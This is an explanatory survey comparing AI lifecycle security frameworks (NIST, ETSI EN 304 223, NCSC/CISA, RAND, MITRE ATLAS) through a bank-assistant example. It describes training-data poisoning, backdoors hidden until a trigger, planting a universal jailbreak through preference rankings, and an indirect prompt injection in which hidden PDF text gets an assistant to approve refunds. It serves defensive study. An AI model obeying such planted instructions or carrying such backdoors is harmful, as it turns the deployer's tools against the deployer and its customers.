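# Security frameworks for the lifecycle of machine-learning and language-model systems: what each covers and what it leaves out

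## The life of an AI system and why its security is divided into stages

A lifecycle security framework for AI is a published document that assigns security work to the stages of a system's life, from gathering training data to shutting the system down. Government agencies, standards bodies, companies and academics have all written such frameworks, and they divide the lifecycle very differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes its main division between training and deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses eight stages, and *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32.

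"All models are vulnerable in all stages of their development, deployment, and use," says Apostol Vassilev, a research supervisor at NIST, in Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025). Security is divided into stages because the people who can reach a system change from stage to stage, and so do the defences that work against them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give the example of "poisoning", which can mean planting text in the training data, in the documents that a finished model looks up, or in its saved memory. Screening the training data does not protect against text planted in the documents.

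Dividing security into stages also has a drawback, because attackers cross the boundaries between them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe an attacker who starts as an ordinary user, plants text on a public web page, waits for a system to fetch it, and uses the result to gain further access. A security team could check every stage separately and still miss that route.

Suppose a bank wants an assistant for customer service. It downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) for others to use. The bank fine-tunes the model on past customer chats, compresses it to run on cheaper hardware, and connects it to a store of policy documents and a tool that issues refunds. It updates the assistant every month and retires it after two years.

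### Making the model

The bank's model begins with a developer gathering terabytes of text. Much of it comes from web pages, and other sources include code, scientific papers and text written by other models. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of six open models, used about 10 trillion tokens of such synthetic text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The artefact at this stage (what the stage produces or uses) is the dataset. Hired annotators, who label data and write sample answers, can reach it, and so can anyone who can edit a public web page. The typical threat is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

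Vassilev and colleagues describe one way an attacker could poison training data. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) estimates that an attacker could also poison up to 0.27% of a pre-training dataset through Wikipedia alone.

In pre-training, the developer trains the model to predict the next token across all that text. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suitable for practical use. Only the developer's engineers, or an intruder in the training cluster, can access the weights directly. But poisoned text still affects the weights and can leave a backdoor, a behaviour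 that stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that nearly the same number of poisoned examples worked on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models trained on 20 times more clean data. This undercuts the assumption in earlier research that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make poisoning harder as datasets grow. The largest model tested is much smaller than K2-Horizon's 375-billion-parameter flagship, so the finding is a reason to worry about the biggest models but doesn't show how vulnerable they are.

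Next, the developer teaches the base model to respond to instructions through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The artefact at this stage is the set of examples, and the people who write and curate it have access to it. A poisoned example can teach the model to comply with an unsafe request in a particular context.

Preference training relies on judgements of which response is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard recipe. The fine-tuned model generates several responses to a prompt, and human evaluators rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then train the fine-tuned model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version. The artefacts at this stage are the rankings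 and the reward model, and the people with access are the evaluators. Someone who corrupts the rankings can plant a word that works as a universal jailbreak, an input that gets the model past its safety restrictions.

Developers don't always keep to this order. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that developers often skip preference training for reasoning and agent work and go straight to reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the outcome. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its flagship by reinforcement learning, merged their weights, and did supervised fine-tuning last. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the more familiar sequence of supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. A framework's list of stages is therefore safer to read as a list of activities than as a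 fixed order.

The K2 Team evaluated its model throughout development and added a safety check near the end. The artefacts of evaluation are test questions and scores. If the questions get into the training data, by accident or on purpose, the model can look more capable or more robust than it is. This is usually called benchmark contamination.

The developer then packages the weights with a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and loading code, and uploads everything to a public hub. The K2-Horizon release contained 380 checkpoints (snapshots of the weights) and 23 compressed builds. Someone could copy any of these, alter it and repost it. Hub operators can reach the files in transit, and maintainers of the libraries that load them can also interfere. The typical threat at this stage is tampered weights, which NIST calls model poisoning because the attacker changes the model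 itself rather than the data. The loading code is also a risk because a repository can carry code that runs as soon as a user opens the model.

### In the bank's hands

If the bank has downloaded a tampered copy, its own fine-tuning may not fix it. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning, and other research in which they persisted through additional safety training.

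Fine-tuning also introduces a new artefact, the collection of past chats, which is full of names and account details. The bank's data staff can access it directly. Customers may later be able to recover parts of it through data extraction, by prompting the model until it repeats text from its training. Rare or duplicated strings are the most exposed. A weaker attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but even that would be harmful if the records were of customers in financial difficulty. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang add that, even without an attacker, fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, because the training rewards completing the task but not staying safe.

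Compression can change how a model behaves, even though it seems routine. The common method, quantisation, stores each weight at lower precision. Batzolis and colleagues point to models that appear benign at full precision but behave differently once quantised. If the bank tests its model before compressing it, it has tested a different model from the one its customers will use.

At deployment, the bank writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. It also sets up retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents relevant to each question and adds them to the model's input. The refund tool makes the assistant an agent, a system in which a model takes actions through tools. Customers can now send text to the assistant, and so can anyone whose writing ends up in the document store.

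The typical threat at this stage is prompt injection. In the direct form, a user types instructions that override the bank's own. In the indirect form, a third party hides instructions in material the model will read. Vassilev and colleagues attribute much of the problem to one design flaw, which is that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel.

Suppose a merchant sends the bank a PDF of its returns policy that includes an instruction, in white text, for the assistant to approve every refund to a certain account. When an honest customer asks about returns, the software fetches the PDF and the refund tool pays out on the bank's authority. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. Screening the training data would not have stopped it, but a spending limit on the tool or mandatory human approval of each payment might have.

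The bank monitors and updates the system for the next two years. The artefacts at this stage are the logs and each month's new version, and the bank's operators can access both. The logs contain whatever customers typed, including secrets. Batzolis and colleagues observe that updates spread automatically, often without manual review, through channels that the recipient already trusts. If the bank also fine-tunes each new version on recent conversations, a patient attacker can poison the model just by chatting with it. Leaving the system unchanged would not solve the problem either. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI.

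The bank switches the assistant off when it retires it, but the artefacts remain. Old weights may still contain extractable customer data, and forgotten access keys may still work. If the bank had published the model on a public hub, a stranger could claim its name and serve a malicious file to any program that still requests the model by that name.

### The older life behind many frameworks

The same bank has probably run another kind of model for years, one that scores card payments for fraud. NIST calls this predictive AI. Staff collect past payments labeled "fraud" or "not fraud", train a model on them, test it and deploy it. Poisoning threatens the training stage. After deployment, the main threat is evasion, in which an attacker alters an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Privacy attacks such as membership inference are also a threat at this stage.

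Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, found that early work on machine-learning attacks followed a similar outline of input data, training, inference (running a trained model) and monitoring. They collected 93 threats from incident databases and research papers, and concluded that attackers most often target testing, inference, training and data collection. But 55 of the 93 threats came from the papers, so the ranking partly reflects what academics choose to attack.

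A language model's life differs from that outline in ways that matter for security. Training now consists of several activities, each involving different people. Vassilev and colleagues also note that different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building, as in the bank's case, where the party answering to customers never saw the original training data. The finished system also keeps taking in outside text. Vassilev and colleagues list "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that a model will read while it runs, as an attacker capability for generative AI but not for predictive AI.

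A framework written for the fraud model can therefore give good advice on labelled data but little on the document store or the refund tool. The guidance is also still changing. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of its next taxonomy, this time focused on attacks against agents, and is taking comments until December 18.

### Which documents bind, and whom

People call all of these documents "frameworks", which hides large differences in force.

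Guidelines offer advice. One example is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, the US agencies for standards, signals intelligence and infrastructure security. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current name for all AI and implies no level of ability. The document sets out ten practices, which it describes as voluntary, for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation.

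Threat catalogues list what attackers do. Examples include MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attack techniques against machine learning, and the NIST taxonomy. These catalogues are not legally binding, as Vassilev and colleagues state explicitly in the NIST taxonomy.

Technical standards contain numbered requirements or recommendations, called provisions, that a company can check itself against. ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, has 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life. Such a standard binds a company that adopts it or is required to follow it under a contract or by a regulator.

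Management standards cover how an organisation runs itself, including its leadership, audits and correction of mistakes. The main one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. An outside auditor can certify a company against it, but certification is voluntary.

Law binds everyone in its scope, and the European Union's AI Act carries fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover for many breaches. A bank operating in the EU must meet the Act's duties for its role, may seek an ISO certificate to reassure its clients, and can treat most other frameworks as advice. An engineer may still find the advice more useful, because a legal duty to manage risk doesn't include instructions for checking a weights file.

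### Four questions to ask of any framework

Security frameworks differ in how finely they divide a system's life. A two-stage framework is easy to remember but obscures a lot of detail. Adding stages captures more of that detail but makes the framework slower to use, as Batzolis and colleagues concede about their own model.

Another question is which stages a framework merges or omits. A framework merges stages when it treats activities with different attackers or defences as one, and it omits a stage when it gives no requirement or advice for that activity. The only way to settle whether a framework omits something is to read its own text, because people who propose rival frameworks do not always read it carefully. Batzolis and colleagues, for instance, find gaps in existing frameworks that closely match these four questions, and then offer a model designed to close them.

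Does the framework tie operations and governance to particular stages? Operations means running pipelines, releases, monitoring and guardrails, while governance means policy, accountability, documentation, oversight and audit. If a framework calls for "human oversight" without naming a stage, the bank has to guess whether that covers choosing chats for fine-tuning, the refund tool, or both.

A framework covers retirement if it tells the bank what to do once the assistant is shut down with its weights, its name, its keys and the customer data.

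## Frameworks that follow the system from design to end of life

The simplest lifecycle frameworks have four or five phases, with names that would suit any software project: design, development, deployment, maintenance and sometimes end of life. Government guidance has tended to take this form, from the guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in 2023 to ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, adopted in December 2025.

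The best argument for broad phases is that they match how organisations already divide the work. NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* follow established practice for building secure software, including a NIST framework. The bank with the customer-service assistant has architects, programmers, a release team and an operations desk, and it can assign each of them a phase without first explaining preference training. With 32 stages, the bank would have to work out who owns each one, and several would belong to a model developer it has never dealt with.

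Broad phases also suit every kind of model. When it announced the guidelines, CISA (2023) said they apply to all types of AI system, "not just frontier models". The bank's fraud model has no preference training, document store or system prompt, but the bank still has to design, build, deploy and run it, so one document can cover both systems.

Frameworks with broad stages should also stay accurate for longer, because training recipes change quickly. A framework with a fixed sequence of training stages would already be wrong about K2-Horizon, whose developers did supervised fine-tuning last, but "secure development" still describes what they did.

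The AI Standards Hub, a UK programme, expects EN 304 223 to give organisations a common baseline to cite in procurement and supplier requirements, and to make audit evidence easier to produce. A small bank is unlikely to negotiate security terms with a large developer clause by clause, but it might get the developer to accept a published standard.

### From four phases to five

NCSC and CISA published their guidelines in November 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries. The 17 guidelines fall into four phases. Design covers staff awareness, threat modelling and the choice of model. Development covers the supply chain, assets, documentation and technical debt (shortcuts that save time now but create more work later). Deployment covers infrastructure, protection of the model, incident plans, testing before release and guidance for users. Operation and maintenance covers monitoring, updates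 and sharing lessons.

NCSC and CISA tell organisations to treat imported model weights as untrusted code, scan them and open them in an isolated environment. That would help the bank if its downloaded model came with a malicious loading script. The agencies also put most of the responsibility on the provider of a system or component, reasoning that users further down the supply chain usually can't see enough to judge the risks.

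The NCSC and CISA guidance mentions retirement only once, in a parenthesis under technical debt that includes "processes to decommission AI systems" among the plans an organisation should have. It does not explain what those processes should contain.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also published a *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in 2023. Its three layers are general cybersecurity, AI-specific cybersecurity and the needs of particular sectors. The framework groups practices by how specialised they are rather than by when an organisation needs them, so it influenced the content of later frameworks more than their phases. ETSI cites it as background for four of its own principles, which cover secure design, threat assessment, testing and monitoring.

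The phases came from NCSC and CISA by way of the UK government. In May 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for comments on a draft code of practice with 12 principles. According to its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, DSIT based the draft on the 2023 guidelines and intended to take it to a standards body. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, most of them from organisations, including industry associations. It found that 80% of respondents supported the plan, with support for individual principles between 83% and 90%. This is decent evidence that industry found the code workable, but it doesn't show much about whether the code would stop an attack.

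The consultation also led the UK government to add a fifth phase, end of life. The principle for this phase covers transferring a model or its training data to someone else as well as decommissioning. The government added two roles at the same time, the "data custodian" and the "affected entity".

DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on January 31, 2025, with 13 principles grouped into five lifecycle phases. It acknowledged that international frameworks disagree about what the AI lifecycle consists of, and presented its own division as a help to readers. The Code is voluntary, but it uses the language of technical standards, with "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

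ETSI (2025) turned the Code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), EN 304 223, followed in December. The provisions read the same in both documents, but their standing changed. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 as a national standard and to withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it.

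ETSI's April specification listed 21 outside documents as necessary for applying the text, including OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework and Cisco's framework for responsible AI. In EN 304 223, ETSI also changed these to background reading, so a company can conform without them.

In *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page for the UK Code, DSIT promised to update the Code to mirror ETSI's text. The trade association techUK reported in January 2026 that the update would come "soon", in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), but DSIT's page listed no update as of May 2026. Another department may now be responsible for it, because the government's cyber security team moved in July to the new Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The delay probably does little harm, since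 ETSI kept the Code's phases and principles and most of its wording.

EN 304 223 refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on how to evaluate a system against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as still in development. Without that guidance, a company that claims conformity has to decide for itself what counts as proof that it took "appropriate measures".

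### Who has to do what

ETSI defines five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy and maintain one. Data custodians control permissions for the data and its integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that may never interact with it. (The definition of this last group literally covers those "not directly affected" by AI systems, which presumably means those affected indirectly.)

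An organisation can hold several roles. The bank is a developer as well as an operator, because it fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, and it is also the data custodian for its customers' chats. Under ETSI's definitions, it takes on the developer's duties for its own changes, including testing and documentation.

Every principle except the one on deployment has a line naming the groups primarily responsible for it. These lines do little to distinguish who is responsible for what, since developers appear in all 12 and system operators in 11, and only the principle on documentation names a single group. The individual provisions are more specific. For example, they require operators to test before deployment, with support from developers.

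In the UK Code, DSIT says that vendors who offer models without developing or deploying them are unlikely to be in scope, and refers them to other codes. Public model hubs seem to fit that description. The bank got its weights from a hub, and someone could repost a tampered copy on one.

### Counting the provisions

EN 304 223 contains 72 provisions, counting sub-provisions such as 5.2.4-2.1. The table shows how ETSI divides them among the phases, how many contain at least one "shall", and which stage of ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, ETSI matches to each phase.

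| Phase | Principles | Provisions | Share | With "shall" | Only "should" | ISO/IEC 22989 stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | 26 | 36% | 18 | 8 | Design and development |
| Development | 5–9 | 31 | 43% | 22 | 9 | Design and development |
| Deployment | 10 | 5 | 7% | 4 | 1 | Deployment |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 11% | 3 | 5 | Operations and monitoring |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 3% | 2 | 0 | Retirement |
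| Total | 13 | 72 | 100% | 49 | 23 | |

Almost four-fifths of the provisions come under the design and development phases. The share is still 76% without the 21 sub-provisions, so it isn't an artefact of ETSI's numbering.

The count of provisions shows where ETSI put most of its text, but it is a poor measure of how demanding each phase is. A low count for running systems does not mean that ETSI neglects them. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures, which nobody yet knows how to do fully. Another, which counts the same, recommends sending staff security updates through several channels, such as newsletters.

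The count also depends on which phase ETSI put each measure under. Testing before deployment is listed under development, with a note under deployment to consider it there too. Continuous monitoring of infrastructure is listed under design, as is reviewing the risks of a new setting "at any stage of the AI lifecycle". The duty to warn users before updating a model is listed under development, although an operator would mostly carry it out after launch.

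NCSC and CISA group much of the same material differently, putting infrastructure, incident plans, hashes and pre-release testing under deployment. If ETSI roughly matched this by moving its principles on infrastructure and testing and its provision on hashes to deployment, development and deployment would have 18 provisions each. Deployment's share would rise from 7% to 25%, with no change to the requirements.

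ETSI's provisions for "secure deployment" are nearly all about communication. Operators have to tell users how the system will use their data, give them guidance and explain security updates, and they should support people affected by an incident. The provisions include no technical controls, so a release engineer would have to look for those under design and development.

ETSI's end-of-life phase has only two provisions, one on transferring assets and one on decommissioning. The other phases contain little about retirement, so this low count is harder to attribute to how ETSI sorted provisions into phases.

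The mapping to ISO/IEC 22989 has a similar problem. ETSI's five phases correspond to four ISO stages, because ETSI's design and development phases fall under a single ISO stage. ISO/IEC 22989 also has stages for inception, when an organisation decides whether to build a system, and for verification and validation, when it checks the result. ETSI addresses both activities but has no separate phase for either. A company that organises its work by the ISO stages can use EN 304 223, but it will have to pick out the testing provisions itself.

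### "Shall" and "should"

Maintenance has the smallest share of "shall" provisions of any phase in EN 304 223. It is the only phase where provisions that only recommend outnumber those that contain a requirement.

ETSI requires operators to record what the system and its users do. It only recommends that they analyse those records for anomalies, security breaches or signs of poisoning, and that they monitor the system's performance over time. The bank could therefore conform without anyone reading its logs.

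ETSI likewise requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage risks, but only recommends that this threat modelling address data poisoning, membership inference and other attacks specific to AI. It also recommends that they build in the means for human oversight when designing a system. If they then rely on that oversight to control a risk, they must back it up with technical measures and maintain those measures.

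Some of this restraint is sensible, because EN 304 223 is a baseline for everything from fraud models to chatbots, and a strict requirement that suits one may be pointless for the other. For example, ETSI recommends that developers and operators use independent security testers, but a small company with a low-risk system might reasonably decide not to. Reviewing logs, however, should probably be required of the operator of almost any system.

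### What the broad phases contain

Many of ETSI's provisions are vague, but some are as specific as anything in a framework with dozens of stages. Broad phases therefore don't always lead to vague advice, as critics of coarse frameworks tend to assume they do.

Provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends that developers record the source of public training data, such as the address of each scraped page, and the date and time they collected it. They need the date because a domain can change hands, so the same address might have held a harmless article in March and poisoned text in June. If a researcher later reports the June version, a developer can use the date to work out which copy it used. The record doesn't prevent poisoning, but it helps with the investigation afterwards. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all.

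Provision 5.2.4-1.2 addresses tampered weights by requiring developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they make available to others. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing the file changes the string. The bank can compute the hash of its own download and compare it with the one the developer published. If they differ, the bank doesn't have the file the developer released. This check only works if the bank gets the published hash from somewhere the attacker can't edit, and it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developer computed the hash.

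The 2023 guidelines from NCSC and CISA recommend hashes or digital signatures for datasets and checkpoints as well, as soon as the developer finishes training. ETSI's provision covers fewer artefacts but makes hashes a requirement. No ETSI provision explicitly requires the recipient to compare hashes, although another requires developers, operators and data custodians to have tools to authenticate their assets.

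Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends an audit log of changes to system prompts and other configuration that affects how a system works. A framework written only with the fraud model in mind would probably not have included this. A bank employee could change how the assistant treats refunds by editing one sentence of its system prompt, without retraining the model or releasing new software. If something went wrong a month later, the log would show who changed what. Although the log is only recommended, a separate provision under design requires developers to keep an audit trail that includes the management of prompts, which would be hard to do without any record of changes.

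ETSI also covers the bank's monthly updates. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires developers to check data and inputs, and to repeat the checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback or continuous learning. That would include checking for poisoning through customer chats. ETSI also requires non-public training data to stay inside the training and development environments, which would apply to the customer chats the bank collects.

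### What the broad phases run together

The biggest merger is of different kinds of training, which ETSI defines together as "exposing [a model] to labelled data and adjusting its parameters to minimize errors". This definition fits the fraud model well, but it doesn't fit pre-training, which uses ordinary unlabelled text, or reinforcement learning.

EN 304 223 does not separate supervised fine-tuning from preference training. Provision 5.2.4-1.1 comes closest, as it recommends documenting the sources of training data and lists fine-tuning data and human feedback among them. No provision mentions reward models, rankings or the evaluators who produce them.

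ETSI's general provisions still cover preference training. They require developers to protect training data from unauthorised access and to check it. But access control won't stop an evaluator who sets out to plant a universal jailbreak through the rankings, because evaluators are authorised to rank responses. A developer would need a more specific defence, such as having several evaluators rank the same responses and looking for one who disagrees with the others in a suspicious pattern. EN 304 223 doesn't identify this need.

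ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection, an attack on a running system, among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but none of the 72 provisions mentions it. ETSI's definition of data poisoning covers only training datasets, so it excludes the merchant's PDF, which sits in the bank's document store and contains hidden instructions. The most useful provision for the bank is 5.1.2-6, which limits a system's permissions on other systems and could stop the refund tool from paying out large sums. It is filed under design, and the bank's engineers would have to recognize for themselves that it was their main protection against instructions hidden in a document.

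The text also does not clearly cover compression. Operators have to test a system before deploying it. If the bank tested the full-precision model, then quantised and deployed it, it could claim to have complied, even though some models behave differently after quantisation. A strict auditor might object that quantisation changed the configuration and so called for a fresh look at the risks, and the text supports either reading.

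ETSI's companion guide, TR 104 128, has information on the AI lifecycle and examples of implementation, but companies don't have to follow it to conform. It began as a guide that DSIT commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect who co-leads a well-known list of the top ten risks for language-model applications. ETSI (2026) also announced a report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles to generative AI, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Its stated focus is on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. These mostly concern how people use a model's output, so the report may not cover the separate stages of training in much detail.

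### RAND's grid

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a guide from the US research organisation RAND, divides the lifecycle into four broad phases: design, develop, deploy and operate. It adds detail by listing 15 families of security controls, such as access control, supply chain security and incident response, and marking the phases in which each family appears.

The resulting grid has ticks in 54 of its 60 cells, and 11 of the 15 families appear in every phase. The develop and deploy columns differ only in runtime monitoring, which begins at deployment. Every family is ticked in the operate column. The grid therefore does little to narrow down what someone should do in a given phase.

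RAND calls this repetition "intentional redundancy", explaining that organisations have to apply the same safeguard differently at each stage and that a gap in any phase can undermine the whole system. This is a fair point. Access control during training means deciding which engineers can touch the weights, while in operation it means deciding which customers can query the model. A company that considered access control only at the start could therefore leave the deployed model exposed.

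But if the safeguards differ by phase, readers need to know how, and a tick can't show that. RAND lists the controls for each phase in a separate table, ordered by how much risk they might reduce. The order is based on a weighted sum of threats from two outside lists, one by OWASP, a software security community, and one by BIML, an institute for machine-learning security. RAND offers this order as a starting point, because an organisation's own threats and existing controls may change it.

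RAND's lifecycle diagram is more detailed than its grid. It splits the develop phase into pre-training, then "instruction/fine-tuning", then evaluation, with arrows for repeating them. ETSI separates fewer steps, though RAND's diagram still has no separate box for preference training. RAND's control tables cover whole phases, so a company would have to work out for itself which controls matter most for pre-training and which for fine-tuning.

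RAND and ETSI also define their phases differently, which weakens the case for broad phases. In RAND's guide, "design" means securing the algorithms, data, people and computing power that go into a model. In ETSI's EN 304 223, it means training staff, assessing risks and planning for oversight, while the provisions on where training data came from belong to the development phase. NCSC and CISA place testing before release in deployment, ETSI places it in development, and RAND includes evaluation in all four phases. Because the phase names are familiar, a bank can assign them to teams quickly. But if it gives "design" to its architects and then switches from ETSI's framework to RAND's, the architects may become responsible for the training data.

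## Frameworks organised by what attackers do

Frameworks organised by attack list what attackers do to AI systems, the access each attack needs and usually some defences. They have a separate entry for indirect prompt injection, which could let an attacker misuse a bank's refund tool. The bank could work through all 72 provisions of EN 304 223 without coming across this attack.

The main argument for this approach is that defenders learn what to look for. A requirement to take "appropriate measures" gives the bank's security team nothing to search for in its logs, but with an entry on hidden instructions in retrieved documents, the team knows to look for invisible text and for refunds that no customer requested. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, reports that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise".

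Catalogues can also grow as attacks happen. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, runs ATT&CK, a database of how intruders attack ordinary computer networks. Its October 2026 release added AI-focused techniques and a campaign entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). ETSI would have to revise a formal standard to make a similar change to EN 304 223.

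A catalogue covers only attacks that someone has seen or imagined, so a bank that has dealt with every entry may still be vulnerable to new ones. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look powerful at first and then fail against an attack their designers did not foresee.

### How NIST describes an attack

NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI, the stage at which it happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

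Vassilev and colleagues list three goals for attacks on any AI system. An attacker may want to stop the system working for others (availability), make it produce the wrong result (integrity), or obtain restricted information (privacy). For generative AI they add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions to produce harmful output.

Capabilities are what an attacker can control. The lists of capabilities for predictive and generative AI overlap, as the table shows for the bank's fraud model and assistant.

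| Capability | Listed for predictive AI | Listed for generative AI | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Yes | Yes | Adding false payments or chats to the training data |
| Model control | Yes | Yes | Changing the weights |
| Query access | Yes | Yes | Sending messages and studying the replies |
| Testing data control | Yes | No | Altering a payment so that the fraud model misreads it |
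| Control of labels | Yes | No | Marking fraudulent payments as "not fraud" |
| Source code control | Yes | No | Changing a library used in training |
| Resource control | No | Yes | Planting a document that the assistant will fetch |

The bank shouldn't read every "No" as a sign of safety. Language models also depend on training code and outside libraries, which the taxonomy covers in its discussion of supply chains.

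The attacker's knowledge ranges from everything about the system in white-box attacks to little or nothing in black-box attacks, with gray-box attacks in between. Researchers study white-box attacks to find out how a system performs in the worst case, even though such attacks may seem unrealistic. They are more realistic against the bank than against a company with a secret model, because anyone can download the open-weight model underneath the bank's assistant and practise attacks on that copy without sending the bank any messages.

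The merchant's PDF with the hidden refund instruction would count as an integrity attack on generative AI, carried out at deployment through resource control. If the hidden instruction were instead to reveal other customers' details, it would count as a privacy attack, though the attacker would use the same access. NIST therefore lists some attacks several times. Its index for generative AI has 20 entries but only 13 distinct attack identifiers, and prompt injection appears under all four goals.

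The index was new in the 2025 edition. In a presentation on that edition, Vassilev said the index would let people refer precisely to attacks and defences, and help companies build products that check compliance. The bank could, for example, use NISTAML.015, the identifier for indirect prompt injection, to specify which attack it wants a supplier's test results for.

### When an attack happens and when to stop it

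NIST mainly divides attacks into training-time and deployment-time attacks, based on the attacker's access. Poisoning requires access to the training data or the weights, while evasion, prompting and most privacy attacks need only access to a running system.

Backdoor attacks involve both training and deployment. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as the only attacks on predictive AI in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. A fraudster would have to get payments with an unusual marking into the fraud model's training data, then put the same marking on a real payment later. Someone monitoring only one stage would see only half of the attack.

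A more practical problem is that defenders may have to act at a different stage from the attack. Membership inference happens at deployment, when an attacker queries the finished model, but the most rigorous defence, differential privacy, has to be part of training.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one customer's record, and a randomised training method M. The method satisfies the original definition of differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

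Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The privacy parameter ε sets the strength of the guarantee. At ε = 0.1, including the customer's data can make any result at most about 11% more likely. Small values usually reduce accuracy, so practitioners often choose large ones. Vassilev and colleagues cite the 2020 US Census release, which used ε = 19.61. By the formula above, that value would allow a result to become more than 300 million times as likely.

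A bound that loose guarantees very little, although actual leakage may be much lower because the analysis assumes the worst case. The taxonomy therefore also recommends measuring leakage, for example by inserting artificial records, called canaries, into the training data and checking whether the model reveals them. Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model's behaviour through repeated queries.

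If the bank waited until deployment to consider membership inference because of NIST's "deployment" label, it would be too late to use this defence.

The taxonomy does contain a more detailed lifecycle. One diagram follows a model from data collection through pre-training, post-training, evaluation and release to a broad public, with monitoring and further improvements afterwards. Vassilev and colleagues use its numbered stages to arrange defences against direct prompting attacks:

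- **Pre-training and post-training:** safety training and training on adversarial examples.
- **Evaluation:** automated tests, expert red-teaming (attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses) and rewards for people who report flaws.
- **Deployment:** filters on inputs and outputs, limits on queries, monitoring, and action against abusive users.

The diagram describes a developer offering access to a frontier model, so the bank joins partway through. Another diagram fits the bank better. It starts with defining the problem and choosing a model, then moves through fine-tuning and evaluation to building an application. Neither diagram has a stage for retirement. NIST still classifies attacks under training or deployment rather than under these finer stages.

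The successor that NIST released for comment in November, SP 2400-102, appears to keep this basic design. In the abstract, Vassilev and colleagues still describe a hierarchy of learning methods, lifecycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge, and they don't announce a finer division of the lifecycle. The larger change is a separate index of attacks on agents, which according to NIST allows "fine-grain referencing". The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents, which describes research on their security as in its early stages. The draft could still change after the comment period.

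### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK. Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) explains that traditional cybersecurity models remain essential but don't fully capture the ways AI opens a system to attackers.

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in an attack, such as getting into a system. A technique is a way of achieving that goal. Mitigations are defences against techniques, and case studies describe particular attacks step by step.

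The refund attack shows how the tactics fit together. The merchant learns that the assistant reads documents from outside the bank (reconnaissance) and writes a PDF with hidden instructions (resource development). The PDF enters the document store (initial access), the assistant follows the instructions (execution), and the bank loses money (impact). A security analyst could look for a way to interrupt each step. This is harder with a list of separate lifecycle stages, because the attack runs through several of them.

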